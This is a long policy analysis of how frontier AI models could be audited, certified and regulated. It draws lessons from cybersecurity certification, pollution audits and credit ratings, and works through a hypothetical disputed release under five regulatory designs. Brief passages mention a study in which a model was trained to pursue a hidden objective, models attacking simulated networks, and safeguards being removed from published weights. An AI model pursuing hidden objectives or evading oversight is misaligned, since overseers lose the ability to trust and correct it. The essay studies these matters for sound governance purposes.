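In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments, even though Microsoft's email service had FedRAMP's approval. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert its own staff had written. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the hack was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft, which had kept using a key from 2016 that it should have retired. The board also recommended that FedRAMP hold special reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

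The government kept using Microsoft's email. Moving hundreds of thousands of officials to another supplier would have taken years and created its own risks, so the power to withdraw approval was not much of a threat. Agencies that build their work around one developer's AI model will have similar difficulty switching, which is a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

### The Pentagon's suspended certificates

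The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive information about weapons and supplies. For years it let them vouch for their own security. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the security rules, and in 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether they were complying.

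Self-assessments can be badly wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a self-assessed cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

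GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes CMMC's three levels. At Level 1, companies with the least sensitive information would assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. At Level 2, most companies holding sensitive defense information would need an outside assessor to check 110 requirements every three years. At Level 3, government staff would inspect companies with the most critical information against 24 further requirements. A private organization, the Cyber AB, approves the assessment firms under a contract with the Pentagon. Before that, a government team inspects each firm's own computers.

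The Pentagon began with self-assessments on November 10, 2025, and planned to phase in outside assessments from November 10, 2026. But on July 13, 2026, it suspended the outside assessments and began a review. As of early December 2026, the program remains in its first phase. Contractors must still meet the security requirements, but they assess themselves, apart from some inspections by government staff.

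Cost was the main stated reason. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, described "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost about $4,000 to $118,000, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration's more recent estimate was about $593,800 per small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The higher estimate probably also includes what a company must spend to fix weak security before an assessment.

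There were also too few assessors. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside assessment eventually. With renewals every three years, each lead assessor would have to assess about 88 companies a year. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage.

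More than 1,100 contractors and others responded to the Pentagon's request for comments, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies said the program should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a good argument for more frequent checks, but the suspension did not add any. Contractors at Level 2 now assess themselves every three years, so the assessments still cover a single point in time and are less independent than outside ones. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside assessments have not resumed.

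The Cyber AB told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already failed and that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the MORSECORP case supports its claim. Many contractors seem to be pursuing certification despite the pause in Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certification or were still working towards one. Redspin, an assessment firm, ran the survey, so the respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

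The Pentagon suspended outside assessments before it could learn whether they reduced break-ins. The suspension shows that a certificate backed by a single powerful buyer can lose most of its force in a day. Frontier developers could easily afford an audit, but the staffing problem could be worse for AI, because a person who can follow a checklist of 110 security requirements may not know how to tell whether a model can do more than its test results indicate.

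### Insurance claims in Britain

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014. It requires five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. In the ordinary version, an organization fills in a questionnaire and an assessor reviews it. In the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems. The science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre own the scheme, and a private company, IASME, runs it, according to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*.

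Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, said in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that organizations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without one. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) attributes an earlier figure, 80% fewer claims, to the National Cyber Security Centre. The earlier figure is easier to interpret because the comparison group had the same insurance policy, so differences in cover cannot explain the gap.

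Differences between certified and uncertified companies might explain any gap in their security records. Fewer than 1% of Britain's five million or more eligible organizations held a cybersecurity certificate in early 2024, according to The Record. Some needed one for a government contract, but many volunteered, and companies that volunteer for a security check probably care more about security than other companies do.

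An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes neither. If only careful companies get certified, and 90% of uncertified companies are careless, then 1% of certified companies and 9.1% of uncertified ones will make a claim each year. Certified companies would be 89% less likely to make a claim, even though the certificate prevented no claims.

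The scheme probably has some effect. Such and colleagues (2019) tested its controls against 200 known vulnerabilities and found that they worked well against attackers using common tools over the internet. Clark also reported that organizations had fewer incidents through their suppliers when they required those suppliers to be certified. This evidence is somewhat better because the suppliers had less choice about getting certified, but companies that impose such a rule may also be careful in other ways. A convincing test would offer free certification to a random half of a large group of willing companies and compare the two halves' losses a few years later.

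Cyber Essentials may work partly because its aims are modest. Most attacks on small companies use known methods, and the scheme's five inexpensive protections stop many of them. An equivalent for AI might cover businesses that use AI agents and require them to limit what an agent can access and keep logs of what it does. We can learn much less from the scheme's record about frontier models, where the greatest dangers are new and insurers don't have years of claims to compare.

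### How browser makers closed DigiNotar

None of these schemes has put a large company out of business for failing an audit. The closest case was DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, in 2011, and neither its auditors nor its government acted first.

DigiNotar was a certificate authority. When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate, which is a statement from a certificate authority that the site belongs to the bank. Each browser accepts certificates only from authorities that its maker has approved. Approval usually requires passing regular outside audits, and DigiNotar had passed them. At the time, any approved authority could vouch for almost any site in the world, so carelessness at one company could put users of almost any site at risk.

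A hacker got into DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. The Google certificate let anyone who controlled an internet connection impersonate Google and read people's email. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and canceled the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the browser makers or the public. In late August an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser posted a question about a strange warning. Chrome had shown the warning because Google had programmed it to accept certificates for Google's own sites only from certain authorities, and DigiNotar was not one of them. Investigators later traced use of the false certificate to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

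The auditors had approved DigiNotar, but Fox-IT, the security firm the company hired to investigate, found that DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated software, its passwords were weak and the servers examined had no antivirus protection.

Google, Mozilla and Microsoft began removing DigiNotar from their lists within days of the Iranian user's question. They didn't need a court order because the lists were part of their own software. Once a browser had updated, it warned anyone visiting a site with a DigiNotar certificate that the connection was unsafe. Website owners had no reason to buy certificates that triggered this warning, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20, about three weeks after the removals began.

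The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar's certificates, which slowed the withdrawal of trust in the company. Mozilla at first made an exception for the government's certificates. The government stopped trusting DigiNotar on September 3, after seeing Fox-IT's findings, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace their certificates. Larger authorities have received much more time. Google lost confidence in Symantec, one of the biggest, in 2017 and phased out its old certificates over more than a year. Symantec sold its certificate business.

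Browser makers also came to rely less on audits. From 2018, Chrome required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, so Google or a bank can search for certificates issued for its websites that it never requested. An outsider can spot a false certificate within hours, even if the authority passed its last audit. AI developers could similarly log each new version of a frontier model, when they began using it internally and which tests it had passed, without publishing its weights. An employee, a customer or a rival could then notice if an entry was missing or wrong.

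### Who would refuse an uncertified model?

Cloud providers that sell access to other companies' models are the closest equivalent in AI to browser makers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refused to offer a model without a current certificate, its developer would lose many of its business customers. But Google and Amazon are part-owners of Anthropic, so they would have a conflict of interest. Browser makers have had similar conflicts, since Google now runs a certificate authority as well as Chrome. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar quickly in part because website owners had many other authorities to choose from, whereas a cloud provider's customers would find it harder to replace a leading AI model.

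Large buyers have more freedom. A bank could require a certificate in its next contract, just as it asks for a SOC 2 report today, and the federal government could do so across all its agencies. Insurers could charge a hospital more if it used an uncertified model. These measures would improve safety only if buyers and insurers knew what the certificate covered and rejected weak ones. If buyers only check that a certificate exists, developers will look for the quickest auditor, and the Delve allegations suggest that such auditors might issue certificates with little scrutiny.

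Customers can insist on certification only for models that developers sell, so a body with legal authority would have to require it for models that developers use only internally.

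## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In most cybersecurity schemes, a company chooses and pays its own assessor. AI developers will do the same under the White House accord. The best evidence on how often this arrangement distorts audits comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Scandals such as DigiNotar can't show how common the problem is, because audits that go well rarely make the news.

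### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required many of its most polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the state's pollution board. Formal safeguards barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off a firm that filed false reports.

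But a plant could still shop around for a favorable report. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, roughly $480 at the time. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half, chosen at random, followed new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

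Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups of auditors.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
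| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the colleges' readings at these plants were over the limit, and the auditors passed roughly two in three of the readings that should have failed. Under the new rules, they passed about one in seven.

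Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. The incentives therefore mattered more than any difference in honesty between firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the board's record of punishing violations, which shows that it often ordered a closure or cut off the power when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but rarely when the excess was small. Accurate audits probably changed the plants' behavior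 because a regulator was ready to act on them.

The trial can't fully separate the effects of the four changes because every plant under the new rules got all of them, and there were too few plants to test each one alone. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution jumped as soon as it began, which suggests it made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is no similar evidence on whether random assignment mattered more than central payment. Duflo and colleagues doubt that either would work well alone, since a plant that still chose its auditor could favor a lenient one, and an auditor with a fixed fee but no re-checks could invent the readings.

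Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The economists' own research network, J-PAL, explains in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. However, the trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who re-check them.

### When bond issuers started paying

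A company that issues bonds pays less interest if a rating agency considers it likely to repay. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's started charging the issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while charging different customers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

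The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. In a summary of the paper, Jiang and colleagues calculate that this cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That looks more like a response to its new customers than a correction of ratings that had been too strict.

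Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove conflicts of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so these investors also benefit from generous ratings. Ownership can matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that when two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's, it gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those shareholders had important investments.

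AI certificates could create similar pressures. A bank that wants the newest model but is allowed to use only certified ones would have a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, even if the bank paid for the audit. Conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors should therefore cover the developer, the auditor's owners and the customers who rely on its certificates.

### Inspecting the accountants

US companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects those firms. Listed companies and brokerages fund the board through a compulsory levy. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors mainly review audits they consider risky, plus some chosen at random, and report how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

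*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the combined deficiency rate for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% between 2023 and 2025, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%.

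A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry group, notes that of the 312 audits by the six firms that inspectors looked at, only one was linked to a company having to correct its accounts. But an auditor who signs without enough evidence may have been lucky that the accounts were right.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a year. His post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), puts the odds that the latest drop happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. He suspects that the board or the SEC, which supervises it, may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members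 and cut the board's budget and staff.

Kramer has no direct evidence of interference and acknowledges that he is speculating. The firms may really have improved, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits. Outsiders can't tell because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. Enforcement has weakened too. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and only five under her temporary successor. But the chair may have hurried to finish cases before leaving.

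The levy stops any single audit firm from cutting off the board's funding, but it does little to protect the board from the SEC. An AI regulator that re-checked auditors would need to publish enough for outsiders to tell whether the auditors had improved or the re-checks had become easier.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. In an older version of the system, the FAA appointed these engineers and they reported to it. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

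Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

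The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing also misled FAA officials directly about the software, so delegation was not the only cause of the failure. Still, people whose careers depended on Boeing were badly placed to correct what it told the regulator.

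The FAA could not easily take back all the work. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. A 2020 law instead required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and barred the company from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganized the unit but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

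A developer's safety staff will always know more about its models than most outsiders, so a regulator will be tempted to delegate checks to them. The regulator could protect them by setting their pay and requiring the developer to get its consent before dismissing them. Even then, they might find it hard to block a model they had spent a year helping to build.

### Who pays when a certificate is wrong

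Boeing's inspectors were Boeing employees, whereas TÜV Rheinland was a separate company that the French manufacturer of faulty breast implants chose and paid to certify it. Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland approved the factory to keep the contract. It may have inspected too little, and an independent auditor could make the same mistake.

The case also shows how long it can take to hold an auditor liable. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, went into liquidation in 2010, so injured women sued TÜV Rheinland. A French court ordered it to compensate some of them in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. The Paris ruling that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent came in 2021, 11 years after the implants left the market. When deciding how carefully to examine a model, an AI auditor might give little weight to a judgment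 that far in the future.

### Rules for AI audits

The Gujarat trial supports taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. The revised FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators, but officials could then assign a lenient one to a company they favored. A public random draw from a list of accredited auditors would prevent this, provided the officials didn't control who was on the list.

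A common fund should pay the auditors, using compulsory contributions from developers. It should set fees high enough to cover the work, including computing power and specialists in fields such as virology. Gujarat's low prices were a sign that auditors were cutting corners, and an AI audit priced below the cost of the necessary tests should arouse the same suspicion. The national rules for environmental audits issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment but leave the fees, and how auditors receive them, to later guidelines.

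Rotating auditors does much less without independent assignment. Gujarat's three-year limit failed under the old system because the plant also chose the next auditor. Frequent rotation is also expensive because each new auditor has to learn how the developer trains, tests and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings like this. A three-year term that the developer could not end early or renew would give an auditor time to learn without giving it a reason to please the developer.

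Audits are harder to re-check for AI than for wastewater. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. If auditors lost pay whenever a second team disagreed with them, they might all use the same familiar tests and not look for anything new.

A supervisor could test auditors by hiding a known problem in a model and seeing whether they find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only the access of an ordinary customer, failed. A supervisor could use such exercises to decide which auditors to accredit and how much to pay them. But finding a planted problem doesn't prove that an auditor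 would notice one that arose by accident.

Liability should be a backstop, because no auditor could pay for an AI catastrophe and unlimited liability for honest mistakes would drive away the few organizations able to do the work. The law could cap damages for negligence at a multiple of the audit fee and remove the cap for auditors who knowingly made false statements. Smaller penalties that come sooner may do more to keep auditors honest in routine work. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate ones.

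Finally, auditors need the right to publish their conclusions and describe any limits on their access, as METR can at Anthropic. Kramer's difficulty in explaining the accounting results suggests that the report should also disclose any change made to a finding after the developer or the supervisor saw a draft, and who asked for it. The auditor could still withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

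### Six developers and a handful of auditors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a few organizations have examined frontier AI models from the inside, and several of them already work with Anthropic or OpenAI. A regulator that assigns auditors at random may therefore have few to choose from.

Suppose there are five qualified auditors, and conflicts of interest rule out two of them for a particular developer. If an auditor cannot return until the other two have each had a turn, the draw is random among three auditors in the first year and between two in the second. Only one is left in the third year, and the order then repeats, so the developer would know years in advance which auditor it would get. With six developers to audit, at least one of the five auditors would also have to work for two competitors at once.

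Random selection can still help if it applies to the work being checked instead of the choice of auditor. The supervisor could choose at random which days of logs to pull, which employees to interview and which results a second team should reproduce. Suppose the second team repeats a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat. If an auditor has faked ten results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the auditor has faked only one, the chance is 20%. The second team should therefore always repeat the few tests on which a release depends and sample the rest.

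The second team shouldn't compete for the same audits. The colleges in Gujarat never audited the plants where they re-checked readings, so they had no reason to go easy on a future client. CAISI or a national laboratory could do the re-checks for AI with far fewer people than it would need to audit every developer. CAISI would face the same political pressure as the accounting board, so its re-checks would be more credible if a body outside the Commerce Department, such as the British institute, repeated some of them.

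The small number of AI developers creates a separate problem. Each one might provide a sixth of an auditor's income, whereas a plant in Gujarat that disliked its auditor could take away only one small fee. A developer could also offer the auditor's best employees much better-paid jobs. The common fund would deal with the threat to income but not with the job offers. A cooling-off period would help, though a long one might put good engineers off auditing.

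Having few auditors may help in one way, because each has more to lose from a damaged reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits but think recent American experience shows it isn't enough without a regulator. More auditors would still help, and the fund could encourage new ones by guaranteeing several years of work. An accounting firm or a university would then have a reason to train specialists, who could start on the re-checking teams and compare their results with an experienced auditor's.

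## How would one disputed model release be handled under each arrangement?

Even an honest auditor achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings. This section uses a hypothetical case, with invented dates and numbers, to show who would have to act under five kinds of regulator.

It is June 1, and a US developer plans to release a frontier model on July 1. Its engineers have used the model since March 1 to write code and run experiments. In the main cyber test, the model tries to take over a simulated company network, and everyone accepts that a success rate above 20% would be dangerous. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts when the developer ran the test, and in four of ten when an outside tester gave it better hacking tools. The tester recommends a two-month delay. The developer replies that few attackers have such tools and that its safeguards would block most of their requests.

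The results are too weak for the developer to show that the true success rate is below 20%, or for the tester to show that it is above. If the rate were exactly 20%, a model would succeed at most once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least four times 12% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out luck. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore lose until someone runs more tests.

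The developer in this disputed release wants to go ahead, though some developers delay a model without being told to. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### An approval agency

Suppose the law requires approval for release but not for internal use, and gives the agency 60 days to decide. To release the model on July 1 as planned, the developer must apply by May 2, so the agency first learns of the model two months after the engineers began using it. The developer submits its own test results, and the agency's staff repeat the most important tests.

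Under the FDA's rule, the developer has the burden of proof, and one success in ten attempts doesn't meet it. The agency would probably refuse approval for now and ask for a longer test with the tester's tools. If the model succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, the same 40% rate as before, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true rate of 20% would do that well only about 0.3% of the time.

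The developer could appeal within the agency and then sue. A court might treat the license as a limit on speech and shift the burden of proof to the government. But a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life, and releasing the model without approval would bring fines and a court order to withdraw it, so the developer would probably run the extra tests.

The most likely failure is a long delay that produces no useful evidence. Officials afraid of approving a dangerous model might keep asking for more tests while the developer's engineers continue to use it.

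### A disclosure agency

An agency with rules like California's might first learn of the model from a confidential quarterly summary of the risks of internal use. If the summary arrives in early June, officials have less than a month to notice a paragraph about cyber tests before the developer releases the model on July 1. The developer tests the model or chooses who does, and also decides whether to release it.

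To penalize the developer, the agency has to prove that the developer made a false statement or broke its own safety framework. The outcome then depends largely on how the developer describes the tester's work. The developer might publish its own result and add only that an outside organization also tested the model. That would be risky under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Developers would have to publish the results of each catastrophic risk assessment under their frameworks, and could not knowingly convey a "false impression" of those results. The bill does not list a tester's recommendation to delay release among the things a developer must publish.

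The developer has no order to appeal, though it could defend itself in court if the state sued. The House bill has the same maximum penalty as California's law, $1 million per violation, but would count each day as a separate violation.

This arrangement can fail even if the developer obeys the law. It could publish an accurate and worrying report on July 1, and attackers could start using the model the same afternoon.

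### A division of an existing department

Suppose the Commerce Department has a testing division like CAISI, and the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders under the July bill. The division learns of the model when the developer offers early access under a voluntary agreement, perhaps on June 1. Its staff run their own tests and advise the Secretary.

The developer can release the model unless the Secretary orders it not to, and at a hearing the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The legal standard is an imminent catastrophic risk, and four successes against a simulated network would be weak evidence of one. A licensed evaluator who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but a tester who wants two more months of work may not have reached that conclusion. If the Secretary did issue a final order, the developer could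 challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The penalty for violating the order would be up to $10 million a day.

A formal order would be hard to defend, so the Secretary might prefer to call the developer and ask for a delay, which would leave the developer with nothing to appeal. When the White House restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that within days David Sacks publicly warned against such restrictions. In a dispute like that, a developer's best strategy may be to find an ally close to the president, and the test results could matter very little.

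### A supervised SRO

Suppose that every frontier developer must belong to an SRO whose rules also cover internal use, and that SRO examiners work at each company all year. The examiners would know about the model by March 1. The SRO's own staff would test it, and the developer would have to show that the model met the standard.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the dangers of such models, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). A self-regulatory organization that paid industry salaries might do better. Its staff could repeat the disputed test in March or April and settle much of the argument before the developer announced a release date.

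If the dispute continued into June, the SRO could allow a release to vetted customers only. A complete ban would probably need the supervising agency's review before it took effect. If the agency had 14 days to decide, a ban proposed on June 10 would be approved or rejected by June 24. The developer could appeal within the SRO, then to the agency and finally to a court. A developer that violated the SRO's decision could face a fine, more tests or suspension of the model.

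The danger here is that the SRO will settle for too little. The other developers will soon have borderline models of their own, so they have reason to want a generous reading of the standard. SRO staff could avoid a fight by accepting a minor fix, such as a stronger filter that skilled attackers would still get around.

### A certifier without legal force

The outside tester might also be the certifier. It learns of the model when the developer hires it and can run only the tests its access allows. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the best independent testers survive "on whatever access they can negotiate".

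The developer can release the model without a certificate. If a certifier refuses to grant one, the developer can complain to the body that accredited it or hire a different certifier. If each certifier independently has a 40% chance of passing a borderline model, a developer that tries three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one certificate. Customers would see the certificate and might never hear about the refusals.

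The penalty for releasing the model without certification is losing cautious customers and perhaps paying higher insurance premiums. A change in the law on damages could increase that penalty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Under such a duty, people harmed by the model could show a court that the developer had ignored a written recommendation to delay. Some developers might respond by asking their testers not to put recommendations in writing.

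### The five outcomes

| | Approval agency | Disclosure agency | Division of a department | Supervised SRO | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learns of the model | By May 2, from the application | Early June, from a confidential summary | About June 1, by agreement | By March 1, from its examiners | When the developer hires it |
| Who tests | Developer, then agency staff | Developer, or a tester it chooses | Division's staff | SRO's staff | Certifier, within agreed access |
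| Burden of proof | Developer, unless a court shifts it | Agency | Commerce Secretary | Developer | Developer, but only for the certificate |
| Who decides | Agency | Developer | Developer, unless the Secretary issues an order | SRO, with agency review of a ban | Developer |
| Appeal | Agency, then court | No order to appeal | Hearing, then court after a final order | SRO, agency, then court | Accreditor, or try another certifier |
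| Penalty | Fines and a court order | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million a day | Fine, more tests or suspension | Lost customers |
| Likeliest failure | Delay without new evidence | Accurate report, no action | Informal political pressure | Lenient bargain | Shopping for a certificate |
| Likely position on July 1 | Held back | Released | Released, or restricted by request | Released to vetted customers | Released |

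### If the model is downloadable from abroad

Now suppose a foreign company with no American office has the same model and publishes its weights on July 1. The company can no longer rely on safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

None of the five bodies could stop the release. The approval agency could forbid American companies to offer the model, and an SRO's supervisor could do the same through cloud providers. The Secretary's emergency orders would cover modified copies and bind anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer, but a stranger running a copy at home might not meet that condition. A separate House bill would require companies to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but a company that complied still could not switch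 off copies on other people's computers.

The disclosure agency would probably receive nothing from a company outside its reach. The government division and the certifier would remain more useful, because they could download the model and test it without permission, much as CAISI tested DeepSeek's. But without a month of early access, they would start on the same day as the attackers. They could help most by telling banks and hospitals which flaws the model finds, so those organizations could fix them quickly.

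### If the model stays inside the company

Suppose instead that the American developer cancels the release and keeps using the model for research. The tester's concern would still apply.

The approval agency and the certifier would lose their influence, because the developer would need neither a license nor customers. The government division might lose its access if the voluntary agreement covered only planned releases. The Secretary could still restrict internal use under the July bill, but would first have to find out about the danger.

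The disclosure agency would do better than the approval agency here. It would still receive a summary every three months, although the developer would write it and the agency could not order changes. The SRO would lose the least, because its examiners would already be inside the company and its rules would already apply. An SRO whose rules began at release would be in the same position as the approval agency.

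A ban on all internal use would rarely make sense, since the developer needs to run the model to make it safer. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A regulator could order a similar pause, for example by allowing tests on isolated computers but not routine coding with internet access.

### A combined design

Congress could divide the work among three bodies. A government agency would have the power to block a model. A self-regulatory organization or a technical office would write the standards and update them every few months, and the agency could overrule it. Accredited auditors would check compliance, assigned at random and paid from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial.

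The developer would have to register the model on March 1, when internal use began, and an assigned auditor would start testing that month. If the auditor still recommended a delay on June 1, it would send its report to the developer and the agency at the same time. Under the July bill's timetable for urgent reports, which would fit this case, the developer would have seven days to answer, and the auditor another seven to judge whether the answer was adequate. The developer would then have to send both documents to the government by June 22, nine days before the planned release.

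Under the bill, the developer could still go ahead on July 1 unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. A combined design could add an automatic 30-day hold, beginning on July 1, whenever an assigned auditor recommended delay. The developer would have to wait while a second team ran the disputed test 40 times. To block the model for longer, the agency would have to prove that the model exceeded the standard, as a court might require anyway. Sixteen successes would probably be enough proof, but eight or fewer would not, and the developer could then release the model at the end of July.

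Compared with an approval agency acting alone, this design would bring in an outsider two months earlier and cover internal use. Unlike a private certification scheme, it would stop the developer from looking for a friendlier auditor. Officials who wanted to block a model would need stronger evidence than a phone call from a worried adviser. The design would still do little about weights published abroad.

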